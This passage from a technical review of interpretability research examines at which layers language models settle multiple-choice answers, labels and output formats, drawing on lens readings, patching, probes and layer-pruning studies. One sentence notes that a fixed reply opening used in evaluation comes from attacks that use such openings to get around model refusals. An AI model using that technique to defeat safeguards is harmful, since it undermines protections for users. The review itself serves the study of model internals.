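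None of this tests the effect of instruction tuning, because the study includes no model that has only been pretrained. The "base" models in its tables are the instruction-tuned models before LoRA training. The LoRA results offer a hint about the later layers. Llama's final accuracy rose by 6 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, while its accuracy from layer 18 on fell by 3 and 5 points respectively, so the improvement became visible only towards the end of the stack. In Qwen, however, accuracy from layer 25 on rose by 9 points on QASC and 7 on MMLU-Pro. These differences are small for samples of 100 questions.

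The formula for the hard decision layer also has its sign reversed. As written, it picks the layer where the winner's average rank increases most from the previous layer, but rank 1 is first place, so an increase means the winner's position worsens. The reported layers match the paper's verbal definition (in Qwen on QASC, the average rank goes from 2.31 to 1.04), so this looks like a misprint, not an error in the analysis.

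Some of these patterns look solid. In both Qwen and Llama, the layer where the jump occurs didn't change when the researchers offered three or five options instead of four, or when they used numerals as labels, although Roman numerals made the jump less distinct. The proposed link between model size and depth has less support. The larger models did jump earlier, but the four models come from four developers and differ in much more than size.

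### When a choice becomes readable

The logit lens shows only when an answer becomes readable, so the jump in the ranking may come later than the choice itself. There is reason to think that such a delay is common. In Olmo, patching identifies layer 24, whereas the lens shows the main increases two and five layers later. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar order in an unrelated task, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also handles sound and images, had to express an emotion. Interventions on the model's states influenced the emotion most at layer 19. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the states, came close to its best accuracy at layer 20. The word for the emotion entered the lens's top 50 tokens only at layer 23 (median over 90 runs).

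*The Hard Decision Layer* itself provides a further reason. The researchers also gave Qwen mathematical word problems and examined the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token of its written solutions. Although these tokens were not answers to a choice among four options, the top token again tended to stabilise around layer 25, but less distinctly. If the pattern holds up, layer 25 may be where Qwen's states generally reach a form that can be decoded by the unembedding, in multiple-choice questions as well as other text.

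The abruptness is probably real. Patching, which doesn't depend on a lens, also shows a sudden change in Olmo, and the tuned lens shows sudden increases in other models. Information about the answer seems to reach the last position within a few layers, but the model may have computed it elsewhere.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at those other positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to predict which option the model would choose. The probes could identify that option from the intermediate layers at the line break after the last option, which comes before "Answer:", but only from later layers at the tokens of the answer prefix.

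Wong and colleagues next tested whether the early signal represented the letter or the option. They shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and applied the same probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still predicted the winning option's position in the list but not its new letter. Just before the reply, they predicted the letter but no longer the position. This agrees with the suggestion that Olmo's layer 24 passes on a position in the list and layer 29 turns it into a label.

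Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use the early signal. They replaced only the part of the state that the winner probe reads, which had a negligible effect at the line break after the last option but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the reply.

A second experiment complicates this result. The line break after each option also carries a signal for whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues transplanted only this signal, along a single direction, between options with the same letter in prompts with different correct letters. This restored 87% of the difference in the letter's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen, so the models do use information stored at the options. One possible explanation for both results is that late attention heads retrieve the letter of the option marked as correct from the individual options, without relying on the summary after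 the last option. The researchers warn against comparing the two interventions too closely, since one changes a single direction and the other changes several.

The model may therefore evaluate the options in earlier layers than the one where its choice appears at the last position. The evaluation happens partly in the middle layers at earlier tokens, and the late layers collect the result at the last token. However, both models in this study are fairly small, and all the prompts follow one template.

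### Candidates first, then a choice

The model also has to narrow its whole vocabulary down to the given answer options. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe how models use their depth in general as guessing and then refining. They applied the tuned lens to four base models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B). In Pythia, more than three quarters of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English text, compared with about a third at the output. Roughly 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer.

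These early predictions may not be guesses by the model. When a state contains little useful information, a lens trained to match the final output does best by predicting the average output, in which frequent words rank highest. Gupta and colleagues tested for such a bias by training a new lens with the weight of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This rules out one kind of bias, but the guesses could still come from the lens's own constant term. The logit lens shows nearly the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, but it is known to be unreliable there.

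Their results on tasks with fixed options are more directly relevant to answer selection. Each prompt contained four solved examples, followed by a question from MMLU or from one of three language tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". The valid labels usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them later. On MMLU, Pythia's leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" led on average almost until the last layer.

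A patching experiment, which doesn't use a lens, supports the division into two phases. Gupta and colleagues took the last-position state from a film review prompt and put it into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but at a later layer it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

This patch mainly shows at which layer the model settles on a set of labels, which is closer to output formatting than to answer selection. The researchers counted only which set the answer belonged to, so their result does not show at which layer the model came to prefer "positive" to "negative". The result suggests that a base model with solved examples in its prompt can settle the kind of label before it settles which label to give. This may not apply to an instruction-tuned model that has no examples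 and could begin its answer with "The".

For three of the four models, the layer where the transplanted labels take over matches the first layer where the tuned lens ranks only valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens puts the transition too late because it ranks "neutral", which isn't an option, among the leading labels for film reviews, and sometimes places a lower-case letter among the options for MMLU. Llama3-8B is the most recent of the four, so the agreement found in the older models may not carry over to current ones.

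The depth at which a token appears also depends on its type. In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in both Pythia and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In three-token names that Pythia recalled correctly, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around 20 and the third around 12. An opening word such as "The" may therefore be a strong candidate well before any content word, although the lens's bias toward frequent words exaggerates the gap.

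These depths mark where tokens first appear, and tokens may settle later. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured when tokens settle in six models. The share that settled in the last quarter of the layers was 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they aren't directly comparable with depths based only on the four answer letters, such as the hard decision layer, which will tend to be earlier.

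### Whether wrong answers settle later

If models used more layers for questions that were difficult for them, wrong answers should settle later than right ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the tuned lens on five models and 11 datasets, some in several versions. Four of the models are tuned to follow instructions or to chat, and the fifth is the Llama-3-8B base model. For each question, the researchers recorded the layer from which the leading answer letter stayed the same. They treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model was uncertain.

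The winning letter's probability rises suddenly at about the same layer whether the answer is right or wrong. The main difference is that it stays lower afterwards when the answer is wrong. The correlation between being wrong and settling late is mostly weak but nearly always positive. Kim and colleagues state that 80% of the correlations are below 0.300 and 97% are above zero, but in their table 58 of the 85 values (68%) are below 0.300 and 81 (95%) are positive. The highest is 0.484, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on SciQ. A correlation of 0.3 means that correctness accounts for 9% of the variation in settling depth.

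Near-ties between answer letters can settle late even if the model does no more work on difficult questions, which could explain this weak tendency. The model gives lower probability to its wrong answers, which suggests that the letters' probabilities are closer together on those questions. Correctness is also a rough measure of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly.

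Kim and colleagues also checked whether the gap grows with ability. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrong answers lagged further behind right ones on datasets where the model scored higher. The trend was just short of statistical significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the two larger models showed no significant trend, so it is hard to attribute the effect to ability in general.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues varied difficulty directly instead of treating wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertainty. They asked models about relationships in family stories and controlled how many steps the models had to combine. Using both the logit lens and patching, they found limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of layers to difficulty. Some of the larger ones needed fewer layers to reach a plausible answer when the question involved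 fewer steps.

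## Putting the chosen answer into the required form

Once a model favours one of the options, it still has to produce the token that labels that option in the prompt. This step is hard to observe with the usual labels A to D, because the letter the model would produce by default is also the one the prompt requires. Researchers can separate the default label from the required one by changing the labels in the prompt.

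### Options with unusual labels

Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D, and repeated the test with O, E, B and P. The three solved examples in each prompt also used the new letters, so the prompt demonstrated the required format three times before the question. Even so, the logit lens showed two of the three models first giving some probability to A, B, C and D, then switching abruptly to the letters in the prompt. Olmo 7B Instruct switched at layer 29 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct at layer 23, counting from 0. These are the 30th of 32 layers and the 24th of 28 (94% and 86% of the depth). The researchers don't list Llama 3.1 8B Instruct among the models that do this. They plot the early probability of A to D but describe it only as "non-negligible", so the size of the effect is unclear.

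If all four familiar letters rise together, the model has settled only that some option letter comes next. If the letter matching the correct option's position rises above the other three, the model has already selected an option but not yet its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the four letters as a group, so either is possible.

In their patching experiments, they copied states from prompts with random letters into prompts with the labels A to D. In Olmo, the copied state decisively promoted the random letter only from layer 29 onwards, five layers after layer 24, which determines the choice when the labels stay the same. This delay makes sense if layer 24 passes on a position in the list, as the experiment with numerals suggested. A state copied at layer 25 would then contain something like "first option", and attention heads in the remaining layers would fetch the first label from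 the prompt they are processing, which is A.

With the labels 1 to 4, patching also points to layer 29, but the lens shows almost no probability for A to D at any layer. Olmo therefore seems to attach the label late normally, but it goes through A to D only with labels that rarely mark answer options in ordinary text. One possible explanation is that a state meaning "first option" lies close to the unembedding vector for "A" because the two so often occurred together in training. The lens would then show "A" even if no layer had selected that letter as the output.

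Earlier work on a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, gives some support for this. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads in it that promote the correct letter based on its position in the order of labels. These heads behaved somewhat differently with labels other than A to D.

Olmo's late switch leaves only two layers after layer 29 to correct an error. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that settling the label so late could be why some models struggle with unusual formats. Much of the ordinary formatting also happens in these last few layers. The solved examples in the prompt raise the option letters above the rest of the vocabulary in layers 29 to 31.

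### Roman numerals

*The Hard Decision Layer* tests a milder label change on 100 questions from QASC. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before the layer with the largest jump, from that layer on, and at the output.

| Model and layer | Labels | Before | From that layer on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 25 | A, B, C, D | 31 | 70 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 31 | 73 | 75 |
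| Qwen3-4B, layer 25 | i, ii, iii, iv | 27 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | A, B, C, D | 28 | 59 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 43 | 68 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | i, ii, iii, iv | 42 | 56 | 73 |

Qwen answers about equally well with all three kinds of label, since differences of 3 to 5 points mean little with 100 questions. With Roman numerals, however, its accuracy averages 57% from layer 25 on and ends at 77%, a gap of 20 points, compared with 2 for letters. The gap is large even if 57% is the accuracy at layer 25 and not an average. Accuracy also rises gradually from layer 25 instead of jumping. Qwen evidently needs more layers before its choice can be read as a Roman numeral.

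Llama doesn't show the same contrast. In its late layers it gains 17 points with Roman numerals and 15 with letters, but only 3 with Arabic numerals. If unfamiliar labels were the whole explanation, the gain with letters should be about as small as the gain with Arabic numerals. Llama also scores above 40% before layer 18 with both kinds of numeral, so some information about its choice is readable earlier with numerals than with letters. The study does not explain these results.

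The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions in the training data seldom use Roman numerals. They acknowledge that an intermediate layer may favour another way of writing the same option, such as "b" or "second", but their method can't test this because it ranks only the four labels in the prompt. If Qwen3-4B resembles the smaller Qwen model above, its state at layer 25 might favour "B" or "2" when the prompt calls for "ii". Including those tokens in the ranking would show whether Qwen selects the option as early as usual and settles only the label late.

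### English words before Chinese ones

The language of an answer is also part of its form. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* whether Meta's Llama-2 models pass through English when they answer in another language. In their main task, the prompt shows four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower). The next token should be the Chinese character for "flower". They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so that they could track the probability of both the Chinese and the English word from layer to layer. They also tested German, French and Russian as output languages.

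They chose the logit lens because a tuned lens, trained to match the final Chinese output, would tend to remove any English stage from the readings.

In the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and climbed steeply over the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70 and Chinese from layer 71, at 89% of the depth. Olmo switches to the labels in the prompt at a similarly late stage, although the two models have little else in common.

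Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, but that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because English made up 89.7% of the training data and Chinese 0.13%. On this view, the lens shows "flower" because that is the token nearest to the concept, not because the model translates into English first and then into Chinese.

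Their argument rests on a measure they call token energy, which shows how far a state points towards the vectors of the unembedding:

- token energy² = average squared cosine between the state and each token's vector ÷ average squared cosine between pairs of token vectors

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A token energy of 100% would mean that the state is as close to the token vectors as a typical token is. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as Chinese replaced English in the lens output. So in the layers where the lens gives an English word high probability, most of the state points in directions that don't affect the lens output. The state in those layers can hold the meaning of the word and the language of the reply without either appearing as a token.

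The results of a simpler task, repeating a word in the same language, also fit this reading better. The probability of the English word still rose first for most languages. Copying a word shouldn't require translating it into English, but an English-leaning concept could appear in the lens whenever the model represents the word's meaning. The English stage was weaker in this task, and in Chinese the correct word rose alongside the English one or even faster. Wendler and colleagues connect this to the vocabulary. The English-first pattern faded as the share of test words that were single tokens increased, from 13% in Russian to 43% in German, 55% in French and 100% in Chinese.

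This evidence comes from readings and the geometry of the states, not from interventions, so it doesn't settle the matter. Patching could distinguish between the two accounts more directly. If the concept and the output language are separate parts of the state, replacing "flower" with "mountain" in the middle layers should produce the Chinese word for "mountain", whichever languages the source prompt used. The later Jacobian lens readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a similar order, with abstract concepts appearing before the upcoming token, but they don't show whether those concepts lean towards English.

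### A brace or a code fence

Formatting in an instruction-tuned model is easier to see when the model is asked for JSON. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its output in a code fence, the three backticks that mark a block of code, unless the prompt forbade the fence, in which case it always left it out. The first token of the reply is therefore either a fence or an opening brace, and the answer comes a few tokens later.

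Using the logit lens, the researchers located the decision between the fence and the brace at layers 20 to 25, with the largest divergence at layer 24. They subtracted the fence's unembedding vector from the brace's and added the resulting direction to the residual stream at those layers. Below a strength of 2.5 this changed nothing, and above 3.5 the fence disappeared from all replies. At 3.5, the replies to the 32 test questions were all valid JSON with the correct answer. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the state it changed. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs had this effect.

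Part of this result follows from the unembedding, because adding the difference between two token vectors close to the output directly raises the logit margin between those tokens, whether or not the model itself uses that direction to choose a format. The random directions don't control for this. The answers also stayed correct, which is more informative. The added vector contains no information about the question, so the model can switch format without changing the content. But the questions were sums such as "What is 73+28?", and format and content might separate less cleanly on harder ones.

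Galeone and colleagues also copied states at layers 20 to 25 from runs that produced plain JSON into runs that would have produced a code fence. This removed the fence in all 10 attempts across Gemma 2-2B and the smaller Gemma 3-1B. They conclude that format is an overlay that can be swapped without changing the content. But copying a state so close to the output is bound to carry over the preference for the first token. The prompts also come in matched pairs, and if both prompts in a pair ask for the same sum, the answer would stay the same even if the copied state contained it. Copying from a run with a different sum would be a better test.

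The preprint also gives evidence against equating the format with that one direction. The researchers subtracted the average state with a fence from the average state without one, and the resulting vector was almost at right angles to that direction. Runs with and without a fence therefore differ in many ways besides the preference between a brace and a fence, and some of those differences could exist well before layer 20.

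Other format instructions seem easiest to influence at the very end as well. *SAIF* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Strengthening the features related to an instruction in the last layer, layer 25, made the model follow it in 64% of cases by a lenient measure. The same method reached 33% at layer 24, and at earlier layers the model tended to produce repetitive text that had nothing to do with the instruction. A change in the last layer reaches the logits almost unaltered, while a change further back passes through layers that may amplify it or break down because of it. The failures therefore don't show that earlier layers lack information about the format. They must have some, since the request is in the prompt and attention has to bring it to the last position. (Fine-tuning on JSON and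 XML output, discussed later, provides a different kind of evidence.)

### The first word of a free reply

In all of these experiments, the prompt fixes the form of the answer or narrows it to a few possibilities, but in ordinary conversation an instruction-tuned model can begin its reply in any form. Wang and colleagues note that such models often begin with a conversational phrase such as "Sure" or with a refusal, instead of the answer. Training on replies to users naturally produces both openings. The mismatch between the first token and the written answer is especially large in models fine-tuned heavily on conversational or safety data.

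Even an explicit instruction to "only give a single letter" doesn't ensure that the letter comes first. *Look at the Text* reports that Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and that Gemma-7B usually began with "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU when its answer was taken to be the letter with the highest first-token probability, but 50.8% when it was taken from the text it wrote. The two methods disagreed on 56.8% of questions. For Mistral-7B, which generally begins with the letter, the scores were 53.2% and 53.6%, with disagreement on 10.2% of questions. Reading the letter probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the scores slightly more robust to changes in the prompt, but still less robust than those from the written answers.

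Training explains why the order of the answer letters' logits can be so uninformative at the start of a reply. If a training example begins with "Sure", supervised training raises the logit of "Sure" and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. This step doesn't reward the model for ranking the right letter above the wrong ones, because the next token isn't a letter. The model can look up the right letter a few tokens later, when it has to output it. Any order that remains at the start comes from other training, or from information about the answer that happens to affect the letters early.

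Other influences can then easily determine which letter gets the highest first-token probability. Wang and colleagues asked models for opinions on public issues and included a template that showed the format with the line "Answer: C". In Llama2-70b-Chat, C then ranked first about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The placeholder C in the template had apparently raised C's first-token probability. Refusals explain part of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers on these questions, but a considerable share remains when refusals are excluded.

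The order of the options also affects the answer. *Look at the Text* shuffles the options and measures how much the answers vary using entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer never changes. For Llama2-7b-Chat, entropy was 1.04 bits when the answer was taken from the first token and 0.68 when it was taken from the written text. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.52 bits with both methods. When the two methods disagreed on more than half of the questions, as they did for Llama2-7b-Chat and Gemma-7B, the written answers were also less biased towards particular letters than the first-token scores, even after those scores were statistically corrected for this bias.

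These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but the problem persists in somewhat newer ones. Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In "misalignment", the most probable first token is not a valid label at all. In "misinterpretation", it looks like a label but has another role, such as the article "A". Their remedy, a fixed opening at the start of the reply, comes from AI safety research, where attackers use such openings to get around refusals. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, it improved the letter-only scores of all eight models, but by very different amounts:

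| Model | Average gain from the fixed opening (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 3.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.8 |

The fixed opening moves the measurement to a position where the next output should be a label. For Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a direct instruction in the prompt worked almost as well, with 70.2% accuracy compared to 72.1% for the fixed opening.

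Telling a model what form to use is not always as good as starting the reply for it, however. On ARC-Easy, the instruction lowered the scores of six of the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90.2% to 78.7%, but rose to 94.7% with the fixed opening. Since these scores compare only the option letters with each other, invalid first tokens can't explain the drop. The instruction must have changed which letter ranked first, so a request about form affected the apparent choice of answer. The fixed opening can do harm as well, and Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions. (A model can also favour the right option internally and still fail to give its label, a failure that comes up below with late corrections.)

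The position where a reading is taken therefore matters as much as the layer when measuring depth. The multiple-choice experiments in the previous section mostly used prompts ending in a phrase such as "The correct answer is:", so their results apply to a position where the model is expected to give a label next. At the ordinary start of a reply, the letters may not settle into a meaningful order at any layer, even if the model goes on to write the correct answer.

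### When the form settles first

With unusual labels and foreign languages, the content seems to become readable before its final form. An audio model appears to show the opposite order. In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that processes sound as well as text, to write out its reasoning before it answers. The training rewarded correct answers and good reasoning. Its first stage also rewarded the required format, in which a pair of tags encloses the reasoning and the answer follows.

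He and colleagues applied the logit lens at the points in the reply where the model produces the opening tag, the closing tag and the answer. At each layer they measured the entropy of the predicted distribution, which approaches zero when a single token has nearly all the probability. The opening tag had the lowest entropy throughout. It came close to zero by layer 45, whereas the answer did so only at layer 47, the last of the 48 layers (counting from 0). They take this as evidence that the model settles the structure of its reasoning before the substance.

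The output format can evidently settle at an earlier layer than the answer's content, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. The model settles the opening tag and the answer in separate passes through the layers, because they occur at different positions, often hundreds of tokens apart. The gap between their decision layers is also small compared with the variation among tokens. Across 31,682 generated tokens with an identifiable decision layer, the mean layer was 43.6 and the median 44, with a peak at layer 47. Low entropy also may not mark the layer where the leading token stops changing, since a token can rank first long before it has nearly all the probability.

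The closing tag is a more serious problem for their interpretation. It is also part of the format, but its entropy approached zero only at layer 47, together with the answer's. The opening tag may differ because it is the same for every question, so the model can predict it without any information about the sound or the answer. To predict the closing tag, the model has to have detected that the reasoning is complete.

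The same distinction helps explain the results from text models. In the patching experiment by Gupta and colleagues, base models settled on a set of valid labels before choosing among them, and the solved examples in the prompt had made that set predictable. The label "Q", by contrast, depends on which option the model selects, so the model can't settle on it before selecting an option. Whether the model settles form or content first seems to depend on how much of the form it can predict without the answer.

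## What is lost when later layers are removed

Lenses and patching can locate the layers where an answer or its form appears, but they don't show whether the model could do without those layers. Researchers test this by running the model with layers missing or out of order. Much of the work has a practical aim, since a model with fewer layers is cheaper and faster to run. In a stack of six layers, the main designs look like this:

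| Design | Order in which the layers run |
|---|---|
| Skipping one layer | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Swapping neighbours | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 |
| Dropping a block | 1, 2, 6 |
| Dropping a block, then retraining | 1, 2, 6, with further training of what remains |

Removing a layer does two kinds of damage. The model loses whatever that layer would have added, and the next layer receives a residual stream unlike those it received in training. Retraining reduces this mismatch, but it also lets the remaining layers take over some of the lost work. A full recovery therefore doesn't show that the missing layers did nothing in the original model. Swapping two neighbours keeps all the components and changes only their order, so it is usually milder. (Weakening the last 15% of layers is milder than deleting them, and comes up in the discussion of late corrections.)

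### An exam score that hardly moves

The best-known early result concerns whole blocks. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To choose a block, they measured how far each candidate block turns the residual stream at the last token:

- angular distance = arccos(cosine between the stream before the block and the stream after it) ÷ π

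A distance of 0 means the direction doesn't change, and 0.5 means it turns by a right angle. They dropped the block with the smallest distance and then, in some runs, briefly retrained the model on web text.

As the block grew, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to 25%, the level of guessing. The fall came at a different point in each family:

- Llama-2 models: 45 to 55% of layers removed
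- Mistral-7B: 35%
- Phi-2: 25%
- Qwen models: 20%

Retraining extended the flat stretch only slightly. The 25% floor suggests the score comes from comparing the four options, because a model that had to write its answer and produced nonsense would score close to zero.

The dropped blocks were mostly deep in the stack but ended before the final layer. Blocks that included the final layer changed the direction of the residual stream about as much as any block of the same size, and Gromov and colleagues advise never removing that layer. They also tried a simpler rule, dropping the deepest layers except the last without measuring anything. Accuracy then fell quickly towards chance, so the original models evidently relied on some of those layers, but a little retraining brought it back almost to the level of the more careful method.

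These results suggest that not every model relies on a single layer to choose a letter. In Olmo, patching traced the choice to one attention head in layer 24 of 32, and removing a large block of deeper layers would probably remove that head. Llama-2 may use more layers to make the choice, or its remaining layers may compensate for the missing ones. No one has tried both patching and layer removal on the same model.

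MMLU scores also understate the damage from pruning. As layers were removed, next-token prediction error on ordinary web text rose steadily, even after retraining and even where the MMLU score stayed flat. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written solutions. It also lowered scores on HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice, so the difference between choosing an answer and writing one can't explain the whole pattern.

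Gromov and colleagues considered whether pruned models fail because they have to write many tokens before they answer. They had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning on MMLU, and its accuracy stayed fairly flat as layers were removed. They take this as initial evidence that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. However, writing out the reasoning had lowered the intact model's score from about 69% to about 43%. If the reasoning wasn't helping, mistakes in it may have had little effect on accuracy.

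### The same questions, scored differently

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, keeping the questions fixed and varying only the scoring. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each shortened model on MMLU in three ways. Option likelihood picks the most probable of the listed options. Continuation likelihood scores the probability of an answer as a continuation of the prompt, token by token. In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the final answer.

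With both likelihood methods, accuracy suffered mainly when one of the earliest layers was missing. With free generation, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The scoring method alone can therefore change which layers appear to matter. (When Song and colleagues state that pruning most layers preserves performance on likelihood scores, they mean removing any one of those layers, not most of them at once.)

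Song and colleagues attribute the drops in free generation to the need for multi-step reasoning and consistency over long texts. A formatting failure could produce the same drop, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom favours a valid letter as its first token even with all its layers. They report accuracy but not the two margins that would help distinguish these explanations.

The study's other tests suggest that the task matters as well as the scoring:

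| Task and model | Scoring | Where removing one layer hurts | Largest drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up key–value pairs, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | First few layers | Up to 80 points |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early layers | Up to 30 points |
| MathQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early and middle layers | Up to 6 points |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Free generation | Certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |

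Layer 35 is the last of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, counting from 0. Song and colleagues removed its attention heads one by one. Removing any one of a few heads, which they call "reasoning heads", lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others lowered it little or not at all.

Removing these heads could also sharply lower the score if they mainly affect formatting rather than calculation. No later layer can pass their output to other positions, so they can influence the rest of a solution only through the next token the model produces. That token may be part of a calculation or part of the formatting, such as the phrase that introduces the final answer. The study doesn't separate these two effects. The pattern also isn't general, because Llama-3.1-8B depended mostly on its shallow and middle layers for GSM8K.

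### A correct answer in third or fourth place

The gap between choosing an answer and producing it is easiest to see in a study that removes no layers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half of the weights throughout the network to zero using WANDA, which chooses individual weights to remove based on their size and the activity of their inputs. The results therefore don't show how the effect of pruning varies with depth, but they show how differently the same damage can look under different tests.

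The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 200 questions in each of nine languages. Every prompt included a passage to read, so the model had little need to recall facts from its training. The researchers asked each question in three formats that gave the model increasing support, and expressed the lost accuracy as a share of the accuracy the model could have lost in that format.

| Format | Average loss after pruning |
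|---|---|
| The model writes an answer with no options in view | 0.21 |
| The model writes an answer after reading four options | 0.10 |
| A program compares the probabilities of the four options | 0.05 |

Wen and colleagues then looked at questions the intact model had answered correctly both in writing and by option probability. After pruning, 12% of the English questions and 50% of the Bengali ones became "recognition-only", meaning the model no longer wrote the right answer but still gave it the highest probability among the four options. For these recognition-only questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions the intact model had already failed, the median rank was 17.

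Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it never picks a correct token ranked third or fourth, while sampling sometimes does. On a subset of the questions, pruning lowered the share with a correct greedy answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but it lowered the share with at least one correct answer among ten samples only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Pruning can therefore remove an answer from the model's own reply while leaving it ranked first when it is supplied. It is less clear whether the model loses content or wording, because a first token's rank depends on both. In the paper's example, the question was when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The study counts the second reply as an error, but it is only vaguer, since 1427 falls in the 15th century. The difference in rank between "Around" and "the" is therefore at least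 partly a matter of wording.

A single solved example in the prompt also removed much of the damage. In Swahili, it reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have clarified the expected style of answer. For lists of options, they did test whether the benefit comes only from showing the format. Wrong options alone lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 42.2%, whereas adding the right answer raised it to 75.8%. But 46.9% is also the intact model's score elsewhere in the study, so this test apparently used the intact model and doesn't show how a list affects a pruned one.

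The effect extends to instruction-tuned models in their own chat templates. The recognition-only share was 38.7% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% in Phi-3-mini, compared with 28.1% in Qwen3-8B. Among the Qwen3 models, only the 8B and 14B versions clearly lost more accuracy on written answers than on multiple choice. The smaller ones lost at least as much on multiple choice.

### Four proposed stages

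In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less harm than skipping. The researchers then checked the components of late layers for signs that these layers help push one token to the top.

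The models were much more sensitive to changes at the two ends of the stack. Removing or moving the first layer left every model with a nearly flat distribution over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. These measurements average over a million tokens of ordinary text, many of them easy to predict, so they could miss a serious drop in performance on exam questions or instructions.

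Lad and colleagues combined the results with readings from further models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, into a hypothesis of four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens; removing the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of meaning | Probes detect word meaning best, but the next token is still uncertain |
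| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | From about the midpoint, the logit lens gives steadily narrower predictions |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and tokens that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons become common and MLP outputs grow |

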